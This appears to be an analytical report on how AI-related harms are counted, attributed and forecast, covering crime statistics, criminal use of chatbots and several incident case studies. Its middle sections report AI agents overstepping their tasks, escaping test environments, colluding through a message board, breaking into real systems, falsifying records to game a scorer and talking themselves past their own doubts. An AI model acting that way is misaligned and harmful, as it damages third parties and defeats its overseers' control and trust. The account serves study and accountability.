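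The agents both overreached and deceived in 25 of the 44 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case. The most serious cases came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", a copy of itself running outside its operators' control. METR judged that the agents were far from able to keep such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down.

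METR's sources explain why 44 is not an estimate of how often this happens:

- 18 cases came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it
- 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models
- three came from an OpenAI blog post
- two came anonymously from companies that took part in METR's assessment of February and March 2026

METR found more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests and, after a quick review, chose the 18 that seemed most interesting. The 21 cases from Anthropic probably reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. METR excluded tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which makes the cases more realistic. But it had to rely mostly on what companies had noticed and published, and could not rule out much worse incidents that they had missed or withheld. The catalogue also doesn't record how many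 tasks the agents completed without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur.

The catalogue also measures conduct, whereas the FBI and the IWF measure harm. An agent that cheats on a programming test and lies about it has shown a worrying tendency but may have harmed nobody. Comparing the catalogue's 44 cases with the 22,364 complaints therefore doesn't show that misalignment is a five-hundredth of the problem. The catalogue also doesn't prove that misaligned agents cause only trivial harm, particularly given that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

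Chatbots' wrong or damaging answers reach far more people than these agents did, but fewer cases are recorded than one would expect. The AI Incident Database has 105 incidents of false or misleading information, a category that covers errors AI systems inadvertently produce or spread. Harm from relying too heavily on a chatbot, or becoming emotionally dependent on one, falls under a separate category for human-computer interaction. That category and the one for social and environmental harm together have at most 40 incidents.

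These numbers could easily leave out most of the harm. As an invented example, suppose that people ask chatbots a million medical questions a day, that 1% of the answers are potentially dangerous, and that one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to an injury. That would cause 365 injuries a year, more than three times the number of misinformation incidents the database has ever collected. A doctor treating one of these patients would see an ordinary overdose or a late diagnosis, because the conversation would be stored on the patient's phone and the developer's servers.

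The database is more complete for failures that happen in public or produce an official record. Police will probably respond when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a court may discover that a lawyer's chatbot invented a case. This may be one reason lack of capability or robustness is the largest subcategory. Discrimination is harder to see in a single case, because a rejected loan applicant doesn't know how the system treated other applicants. The database still has 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation.

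The FBI's complaint centre also has no equivalent in these sources for financial losses from AI mistakes. A company whose chatbot gives customers wrong prices will usually absorb the cost or argue about it privately. The deliberate share of the money lost through AI is therefore unknown. Comparing the $893 million with a handful of publicised business errors would make almost all of it look deliberate, as Verizon's breach data do, because victims of crime have somebody to report to.

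### How far criminals have adopted AI

AI developers can see how some offenders use their products. OpenAI began reporting such cases in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted over 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is about two a month, though each network may have had many members and OpenAI decides which cases to publish. The published cases include covert political campaigns and state surveillance as well as crime.

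The offenders mostly added AI to methods they already had. OpenAI described an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different stages of the work. A developer that sees only the messages written with its own model therefore can't see the whole scam, and often can't tell whether anybody paid.

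The best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals comes from their own discussions. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for AI-related words, and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one member of the team went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

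Before looking at the results, the researchers described two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a single offender buys AI software that runs most of a criminal business. In "vibercrime", the milder future, offenders use chatbots to write code and handle routine administration, and the business itself changes little. The evidence was much closer to vibercrime, but fell short of even that in one respect, because chatbots had not significantly lowered the level of skill a newcomer needed.

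Chatbots have made programming easier for beginners in legitimate work, but unskilled offenders didn't need to program. They could already buy or copy ready-made attack tools and fraud scripts, which worked better for them than chatbot code they couldn't repair. Newcomers also valued the forums for company and status, which a chatbot couldn't replace, as much as for technical knowledge. The people who gained most from AI coding tools were already skilled, and they used them as any programmer might, to check errors and look up how to do things.

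"Dark AI" products had less effect than their publicity suggests. Sellers advertised WormGPT and similar chatbots as free of safety restrictions and often as trained on criminal material. Many forum members asked for free access, but very few discussed whether the products had helped them commit a crime. Most members who used AI used mainstream products. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that the restrictions on those products were limiting new kinds of harm.

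AI made more difference to crimes that already relied on mass automation, such as running networks of fake social media accounts, manipulating search engine rankings and some romance scams. Dull work often limits the growth of these businesses, and language models are good at answering customers, keeping accounts and writing thousands of slightly different messages. Varying the messages also helps offenders get past filters that look for repeated text. In the expected loss formula, AI appears to have raised the number of attempts and perhaps the chance that each one succeeds, but nobody has measured either increase across a whole type of fraud.

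Hughes and colleagues studied the forums and left out organised crime groups and states, whose use of AI may be more advanced, as Anthropic claimed of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Offenders who have found a profitable method also have good reason not to explain it to competitors. The main sample ended in December 2025, and AI coding tools have improved quickly since then. In a further sample that ran to July 2026, discussion of Anthropic's model Claude rose rapidly early that year. The findings from 2025 may therefore already understate how much offenders use AI to write software, although the rise in discussion does not prove that crime increased.

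Hughes and colleagues are also sceptical of much of the other evidence. Security companies have a commercial reason to present a few experiments as a major trend. Laboratory tests show what expert researchers can do with a model, but this may be neither practical nor profitable for a criminal. A developer's report that it has banned a scam network deserves more weight, because the developer has seen the requests. But such a report usually shows only that the scammers tried to use AI, and the losses may have been the same without it.

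The evidence that AI is used in fraud is fairly strong because victims, developers and forum members all describe it. The evidence is weaker for break-ins and malicious software, and the near absence of cases is hard to interpret. Only 16 of the FBI's 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, but a company attacked with ransomware cannot tell whether a chatbot helped write the program. The forum discussions are better evidence because offenders know which tools they used.

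## How should cases be counted in which people and machines are both at fault?

Many harms from computing require both a person's decision and a program that behaves in a way somebody didn't expect. Any count of deliberate and accidental harm has to classify these cases, and the obvious rules for doing so give different results. Five cases show how much the results differ, two from before modern AI and three involving AI agents.

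### The Morris worm and the Horizon accounts

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Morris Case Brief*, he wanted to demonstrate security flaws. He meant the worm to spread quietly, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. An owner could have kept it out by making a clean machine report an infection, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. Copies piled up until computers stopped working, and the clean-up cost between $200 and $53,000 at each site.

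A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to do damage, not only that he meant to get in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit rejected this argument and held that intentional access without permission was enough. The legal scholar Kerr cites a 1996 case in which another federal appeals court rejected the same argument. The law therefore treats the worm as a crime, although the act Morris intended, entering the machines, was not what hurt most of the victims.

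In the Horizon case, the machine's fault came first and people then did the damage. Horizon was the accounting system used in the branches of the Post Office, a state-owned British company. Faults in the software made some branches appear to be short of money, and the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran them. This led to about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* adds that at least 59 more people contemplated suicide.

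In the Post Office Horizon scandal, people went to prison because the computer system showed wrong balances and because managers, investigators and prosecutors believed those balances, or claimed to. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, spoke of "misplaced reliance" on the system's accuracy. His July 2025 report was harsher, finding that a number of senior people knew of bugs in the original system but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025).

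Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he also found that Post Office employees, senior and junior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. A manager who knew the figures might be false and still pursued a sub-postmaster for the money knowingly wronged somebody for gain, which is misuse, while a manager who merely should have known was negligent. This finding is harder to classify because the same prosecutions could be either, depending on what each person knew perhaps twenty years ago.

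### Three cases with AI agents

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group misled Claude about the purpose of the work, directed it at about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

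That percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures how the work was divided, not who was responsible. Claude would not have attacked anyone if the people behind GTG-1002 had not acted.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The company was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had left off safeguards that protect its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of the test environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke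 into OpenAI's own systems. The only customer content they reached at Hugging Face was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a similar test (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their main conclusion about motive, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to make the automatic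 scorer accept answers obtained by cheating. The attack was useless even for that purpose, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack partly to misalignment. The agents cheated for higher scores, kept trying tasks that may have been impossible, and adopted aims from one another's messages. It also describes human failures. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests, and one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved the monitoring using lessons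 from this incident, so it should perform better on this incident than on the next one.

In the records that OpenAI published in August, some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised or unethical and refused to join. Another had similar doubts and stopped, but resumed when a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. These records complicate early coverage, which suggested that the models didn't realise they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

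OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The exercises told Claude to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and said that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models behaved:

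- Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

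Anthropic considers these breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software through which a model acts). That conclusion is more comfortable for a company that sells the model, and it fits the third case much better than the first. Claude lacked the crucial fact at the start of every run, so its first steps were mistakes in Shah and colleagues' sense. But Opus 4.7 later had that fact and continued, which looks more like misalignment. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September and engaged METR to investigate (The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*).

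### What three rules do with the five cases

An analyst who must assign each case either to people or to the machine could use one of three rules. The first is based on intention, as is the definition of misuse. The second is based on who or what took the last step before the harm. The third is based on the safeguard that would have stopped the harm. Under this rule, the case goes to people if the safeguard exists to keep out hostile people, and to the machine if it exists to catch a system's own faults.

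| Case | Intention | Last actor | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Disputed: he meant to enter the machines but, he said, not to disable them | Machine | People: ordinary computer security |
| Horizon | People if managers knew the accounts could be wrong, otherwise machine | People | Machine: an independent check of the accounts |
| GTG-1002 | People | Machine, for most of the work | People: detection of abusive customers, and security at the targets |
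| Attack on Hugging Face | Machine | Machine | Both: isolation and security, and monitoring of the agents |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Machine | Machine | Both: a check of the test set-up, and stronger passwords at the victims |

Only GTG-1002 is clearly attributed to people under the intention rule, and only Horizon is under the last-actor rule. Both rules could therefore lead to the same count of one case out of five, even though the case is different.

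The last-actor rule is the worst of the three. It would class nearly all automated crime as machine failure, and that share would grow as criminals delegated more of the work. It also gives silly results in individual cases. Mythos 5 uploaded its package to a public library, and the security company's scanner then downloaded and ran it, so the last actor was the victim's security software.

People who classify real cases already use different rules. The OECD's automated entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls Anthropic's breaches a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, focused instead on safeguards when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. He said the Hugging Face incident was "entirely foreseeable" and that the company should answer for it (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’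 AI agent hack*, 2026).

The safeguard rule is the most useful for deciding what to fix, but its shares can add up to more than 100%, because several safeguards could each have prevented the same harm. Suppose a thief uses a software bug to steal $1 million. Stopping the thief would have prevented the whole loss, and so would fixing the bug, so the two shares total 200%. An analyst could credit each safeguard with half the loss to bring the total down to 100%, but that would understate how much each one would have saved.

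A total of deliberate harm should classify cases by intention and count mixed cases separately. The Morris worm would be a mixed case because its release was deliberate but the damage was unintended. The Horizon case would remain one until someone establishes who knew what. The analyst can then list, separately, every safeguard that was missing in each case.

### One weakness, two routes

Engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from a harm to the combinations of events that could produce it. An AND gate means that every event below it has to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Here is a small tree for the theft of a company's customer records:

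```
Customer records stolen
└─ OR
   ├─ Criminal route (AND)
   │    ├─ a criminal tries to get in
   │    └─ access control is weak
   └─ AI route (AND)
        ├─ an AI agent goes beyond its task
        └─ access control is weak (the same weakness)
```

Weak access control appears twice, but it is a single fact about the company, what engineers call a common cause. The 2026 cases include weaknesses that a criminal could also have used. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and Claude got into some systems through weak passwords.

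Now take some invented probabilities for one year. There is an 80% chance that a criminal tries, a 50% chance that an agent goes beyond its task, and a 30% chance that access control is weak. These three events are independent of one another, and each route leads to at most one theft. The separate routes then have these chances:

criminal route: 80% × 30% = 24%

AI route: 50% × 30% = 15%

An analyst who has one team for crime and another for AI failures might receive these two numbers and combine them as if they were independent:

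1 − (76% × 85%) = 35.4%

The correct calculation counts the weakness once. At least one theft happens if access control is weak and at least one of the two intruders turns up:

30% × (1 − 20% × 50%) = 27%

Treating the routes as independent overstates the chance of at least one theft by almost a third. It also understates the chance of both thefts in the same year, giving 24% × 15% = 3.6% when the correct figure is 30% × 80% × 50% = 12%. If each theft costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $390,000 on either calculation, because expected losses add up whether or not the routes are linked. But a $2 million loss is more than three times as likely as the analyst thinks, which matters to a company that could survive one theft but not two.

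Separate teams can also reject a repair that is worth making. Suppose the second theft in a year costs nothing extra because the records are already public. Fixing access control would then save 27% of $1 million, or $270,000 a year. Each team counts only the savings from its own route, so the crime team values the repair at $240,000 and the AI team values it at $150,000. If the repair costs $250,000 a year, neither team will pay for it.

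A common cause of failure does more harm when a company relies on several layers of defence. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from one stolen administrator password that disables both, they fail together at least 5% of the time, which is at least five times the risk the company assumed. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for part of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's technical report on the incident recommends overlapping, independent controls and says the same principle applies to human attackers.

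The events at the top of the tree may also share a cause. The same report warns that criminals will deliberately use groups of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A more capable model could then make both a criminal's attempt and an agent's misbehaviour more likely in the same year, and the example's assumption that they are independent would be wrong.

### Does the division itself mislead?

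Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that sorting harms into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step of a long causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step and neglects the earlier conditions that made it possible or likely.

Horizon supports them. An inquiry into faulty software would have recommended better testing, and one into dishonest managers would have recommended punishing them, but either could have missed the arrangement that let one organisation run the accounts, demand the missing money and bring the prosecutions. The attack on Hugging Face also supports them. Calling it misalignment suggests that the answer is better training, but the agents would not have got nearly as far if someone had stopped the test on 27 June.

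The usual reply is that prevention still needs the division because deterrence works only on people. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. That sentence might deter another student, but no sentence could have affected the worm. An AI agent is a harder case because it can take a penalty into account. OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so many of them tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Human criminals also destroy evidence, but some people are deterred from committing the crime at all. A developer can also retrain or delete an AI system, which no court can do to a person.

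The reply is right about machines, but deterrence can still help against machine failure, because people build, test and run these systems and the law can penalise them for carelessness. Bonta doesn't have to show that anybody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards, and that this was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations, but if one upholds them, other developers will have a reason to isolate their tests properly, even though the harm was an accident.

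The money might not be much of a reason. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be up to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models could cost far more.

Deterrence can also fail against people who do intend harm. The members of GTG-1002, if Anthropic is right about them, work for a state that is unlikely to hand them over to an American court. Deterrence therefore depends on whether a threat can reach someone who can prevent the harm, and intention is only a rough guide to that.

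The top of the fault tree still needs to separate criminals from straying agents, because the two need separate probability estimates and remedies. Arrests and smaller profits can make criminals try less often, while better training can make agents stray less often. The weakness they share doesn't need this separation, because a company can replace a bad password without knowing whether a person or an agent would have guessed it.

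## How good were earlier predictions of misuse?

Forecasters of computer misuse have usually been right about what would become technically possible. They have often been wrong about which abuses would become common and how soon, and they missed some of the largest harms. Five warnings are specific enough to compare with what happened later.

| Warning | Claim | Could be judged by | Outcome by late 2026 | Still disputed |
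|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Electronic Pearl Harbor", 1990s | A surprise attack would cripple American power, telephones or banking | 2006, for the CIA director's version | No such attack, but much spying, theft and extortion | Whether one is still likely |
| Report on malicious use of AI, 2018 | AI would make attacks cheaper, better targeted and harder to trace | 2023 | Right about the direction, about two years early on automated hacking | How much harm AI added |
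| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | People would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation | No date given | No known wave of misuse from GPT-2, but offenders use later models this way | Whether the delay helped |
| Ranking of AI-enabled crimes, 2020 | Faked audio and video were the greatest concern | About 2035 | Fakes are common, but other highly ranked crimes are not | How much of the money lost to fraud depends on fakes |
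| Election deepfakes, 2024 | Deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale | End of 2024 | Few known deceptive cases, most of them cheap to make without AI | The effect of fakes that nobody recorded |

### The electronic Pearl Harbor

The security analyst Winn Schwartau coined the phrase in testimony to Congress in 1991. Elon University's collection of early predictions includes a 1995 version from Ronald Gove of the defence contractor SAIC, who thought an attacker needed only a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience. A group of hackers called L0pht testified at a U.S. Senate hearing in the late 1990s (*S. Hrg. 105-614*) that a few skilled people with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. Peter Neumann, the collector of computer mishaps, agreed that massive coordinated attacks were possible.

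A prediction that something is possible has no deadline, so nobody can show that it was wrong. Deutch (1996), then director of the CIA, was more precise when he told a Senate subcommittee in June 1996 that the organised threat would grow over the next decade. He said he worried most about a coordinated attack on services such as electricity, air traffic control or finance. Nextgov's *Deutch favors center to avoid 'electronic Pearl Harbor'* (1996) reports that he did not know whether an electronic Pearl Harbor would come, but was sure of "some very unpleasant circumstances". By 2006 the threat had grown and no electronic Pearl Harbor had happened, so his cautious prediction did well.

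Deutch was less worried about theft. He said computer thefts from banks appeared to be isolated and did not yet seriously threaten national security, although he acknowledged they might grow. In 2025 the FBI's complaint centre received reports of almost $21 billion in losses.

Hackers did later attack infrastructure. They cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, and the NotPetya malware caused far more damage in 2017. The best-known attacks on the American government were espionage, including the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management and the break-ins through SolarWinds, a supplier of network software. Brandon Valeriano, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that neither came close to the death and destruction that the Pearl Harbor analogy implies. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) found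 that American policy debate from 1991 to 2016 concentrated on disasters of that kind. Since Russia interfered in the 2016 election, many critics have called this the wrong focus.

Some of the numbers behind the warnings were also weak. One widely quoted figure was 250,000 break-ins to Pentagon computers in 1995. George Smith explained its origin in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* in 1998. A defence agency had received about 500 reports and assumed that these were 0.2% of all intrusions:

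500 ÷ 0.002 = 250,000

If victims had reported 2% of intrusions instead, the estimate would have been 25,000. Taber found the same weakness in the $300 million estimate of computer crime.

Smith's own predictions were worse than his criticism. He doubted that a military organisation could easily recruit and motivate a team of virus writers, but Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, showed that states could do so. He also thought commanders would dislike a weapon that could spread back to their own side, but Russia released NotPetya anyway, and it reached Russian companies.

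### Warnings about AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) looked about five years ahead and predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. Its examples included phishing messages tailored automatically to each victim, automated hacking, forged videos of politicians and drone attacks. By 2023 fraudsters were using cloned voices and chatbots, mostly for crimes they already knew how to commit. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Claude carried out most of the operation, fits the forecast of automated hacking but came in 2025, after the period the report covered. The report gave no amounts, so it is hard to say how much AI-assisted crime would have been enough to confirm its predictions.

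OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, in February 2019, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released progressively larger versions, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full 1.5 billion in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Offenders now use much better chatbots for these purposes. OpenAI therefore predicted the kinds of misuse correctly, but GPT-2 was too weak to be worth using for them.

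*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell et al., 2020) describes a two-day workshop in which 31 experts ranked 20 crimes that AI might enable over the next 15 years. They considered the harm, the profit, how easy the crime would be and how hard to stop. They put faked audio and video first, and one of their examples was a criminal posing as a child on a video call to elderly parents. That crime now exists, although recorded losses from cloned-voice calls to relatives are still small. The experts also put the use of driverless vehicles as weapons in the top group, but this has not become a recognisable type of crime. They ranked crimes by how concerning they were rather than how often they would happen, so a rare crime near the top does not refute the ranking, and nine of the 15 years remain.

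The warnings about elections could be tested much sooner. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, then examined 78 election deepfakes that *Wired* magazine had collected worldwide during 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. They estimated that content similar to the deceptive deepfakes would usually have been cheap to make without AI. For example, a mimic could have recorded the fake call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

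This is good evidence that deceptive deepfakes did not appear in public in the numbers people feared. It is weaker evidence about private messages, which journalists seldom see, and it does not show whether any of the 78 changed a vote.

### Harms that forecasters missed

Ransomware existed for more than twenty years before it became a major crime. In 1989 Joseph Popp mailed about 20,000 floppy disks containing a program that made victims' files unusable and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung publicly described how a virus could encrypt files so that only the attacker could unlock them, but an extortionist still needed to collect the money without leading the police to a bank account. Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, made that much easier. In 2013 a program called CryptoLocker combined strong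 encryption with ransoms in bitcoin, and many imitators followed.

Investment fraud grew for similar reasons. Messaging apps let scammers reach strangers in other countries cheaply, and cryptocurrency let victims send large sums that no bank could recall. In 2025, investment fraud accounted for more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre. The 2020 ranking has no separate entry for investment fraud or sexual deepfakes.

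The omission of sexual deepfakes is harder to excuse because people were already making them. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in late 2017. Brundage and colleagues discussed forged video mainly as a political threat, but when Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, counted nearly 15,000 online in 2019, it found that 96% were pornographic.

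These cases suggest that a capability becomes a common crime when offenders gain from it, when cheaper methods fall short, and when offenders can turn what they steal into money. Ransomware became common only once criminals had a safe way to collect ransoms. People trying to mislead voters had less need for deepfakes because they could already put misleading captions on old photographs for free. Sexual deepfakes faced neither obstacle, since the offender wants the image itself and previously had no cheap way to make a convincing video of a chosen person, so harm followed almost as soon as the tool was available.

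"Pays" has to include revenge, sexual gratification and political advantage, or the rule would leave out most sexual deepfakes and all sabotage by states. Deutch made a related point when he told senators that a threat requires intent as well as capability, and that an attacker on infrastructure would also need access, detailed knowledge of the target and some way to judge the effect. Smith thought viruses were pointless as weapons because they required inside knowledge, and an attacker with an accomplice in the building could have that person smash the server with a hammer.

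The rule explains delays much better than it predicts them. Nobody in 1996 could have worked out that a usable digital currency was 13 years away. But an analyst can use the rule to decide what to watch besides AI models, and a new way to move money across borders should be high on the list.

### Known viruses and actual infections

Computer viruses provide the best early numbers on the gap between capability and harm. Kephart and White analysed incidents in a large, stable group of PCs in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever caused an incident. NIST cited the study as showing that the number of known viruses was growing exponentially while the number of incidents was not. Medium and large North American businesses had about one incident per 1,000 PCs every three months, with perhaps three or four machines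 infected in each.

The number of viruses did not grow "exponentially". *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reported that the rate at which new viruses appeared had risen roughly linearly, to three or four a day. The total therefore grew at most with the square of time, much more slowly than an exponential would. Of the thousands of viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system, less than 10% had appeared in a real incident among the several hundred thousand PCs that the researchers monitored. Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the latest year.

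White and colleagues explained this with a model from the study of disease. Each day an infected machine has some chance of infecting another (the birth rate) and some chance of having the virus found and removed (the death rate). A virus can spread widely only if the birth rate is higher. Suppose the birth rate is 5% and the death rate 4%. Early in an outbreak, each infected machine then infects 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 others on average before somebody cleans it, and the infection can grow. If better checking raises the death rate to 6%, the average falls to 0.83 and the virus dies out. Most viruses never passed this threshold, and the rest spread slowly, partly because people swapped disks within small groups.

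In 1994 the same model helped the researchers predict that viruses in the start-up section of a disk would become more common and that viruses attached to program files would decline. Windows often would not start on a machine with a file virus, so users had to remove the virus, but Windows usually ran normally with a start-up virus. By mid-1995 start-up viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents. The forecast succeeded because the researchers asked what a virus needed to survive. They could not have learned this by counting new viruses, and a list of harmful tasks that an AI model can perform has the same limitation.

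### Why some threats attract too much attention

NIST observed in 1995 that hackers often received more attention than commoner and more dangerous threats, and gave three reasons from the Justice Department's Computer Crime Unit:

- Hackers were a newer problem. Organisations had always had to worry about their own employees and could discipline them, which did not work on outsiders.
- Nobody knew what a hacker wanted. Some browsed, some stole and some did damage, so the possible harm seemed to have no limit.
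- Hackers were anonymous, which made everyone feel exposed. If a house painter steals a piece of jewellery, the neighbours simply avoid hiring him, but if an unknown burglar takes it, the whole street feels at risk.

All three reasons apply well to election deepfakes but poorly to investment fraud, because investment fraud looks like an old crime with an obvious motive, and many people believe they would not have fallen for it.

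Commercial interest can add to the attention misuse gets. Smith pointed out that a 1997 Pentagon advisory report, which recommended spending $580 million on security research, had an SAIC executive as a main author. SAIC sold computer security and also employed Gove. These ties are a reason to check their evidence, but they don't make their claims wrong.

The attention to hackers also turned out to be justified, though it came early. Outsiders caused few of the losses in Courtney's survey but are behind most recent breaches. A company that ignored outsiders in 1993 because its employees were the bigger problem would have been right at the time but badly prepared ten years later.

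### Error or successful prevention?

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts, so a forecaster can always claim credit when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Sometimes the defence leaves evidence that shows whether the claim is true.

The Michelangelo virus was designed to overwrite part of the hard disk of any infected PC started on 6 March. As that date approached in 1992, predictions rose to millions of damaged machines, and people queued to buy anti-virus software. Very few disks were lost. White and colleagues at IBM had good evidence that the prediction was wrong and that the rush to buy software had not averted a disaster. If millions of machines had been infected, the people searching them would have found millions of copies. They found Michelangelo only about a third as often as Stoned, an older and much less harmful virus. The IBM team had estimated that ordinary hardware faults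 would destroy about as many disks that day as Michelangelo would.

Comparing threats that a defence should affect equally can also help show whether the defence caused a decline. File viruses became rare after 1992, while start-up viruses increased. Anti-virus software detected all the common viruses of both kinds, so it should have reduced both. White and colleagues, who developed such software themselves, concluded that it did not explain the worldwide trend. It did make outbreaks much smaller within organisations that combined it with central handling of incidents.

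OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 tested whether the earlier delay had prevented misuse. No known wave of misuse followed, so the delay had probably not been preventing one. The test is imperfect because readers may not recognise machine-written spam. The election case is less clear. AI companies had promised to act against deceptive election content, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused over 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone determined to deceive could use a less restricted tool. The availability of other cheap methods is therefore a better explanation than the refusals.

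Current forecasts have the same problem. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that both supporters and critics of AI expect cyber disruption to become a normal part of life. *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026), a Greek account of that article, said that more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and security expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the following 18 months. *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) reported that the investment firm Bridgewater was managing money on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year.

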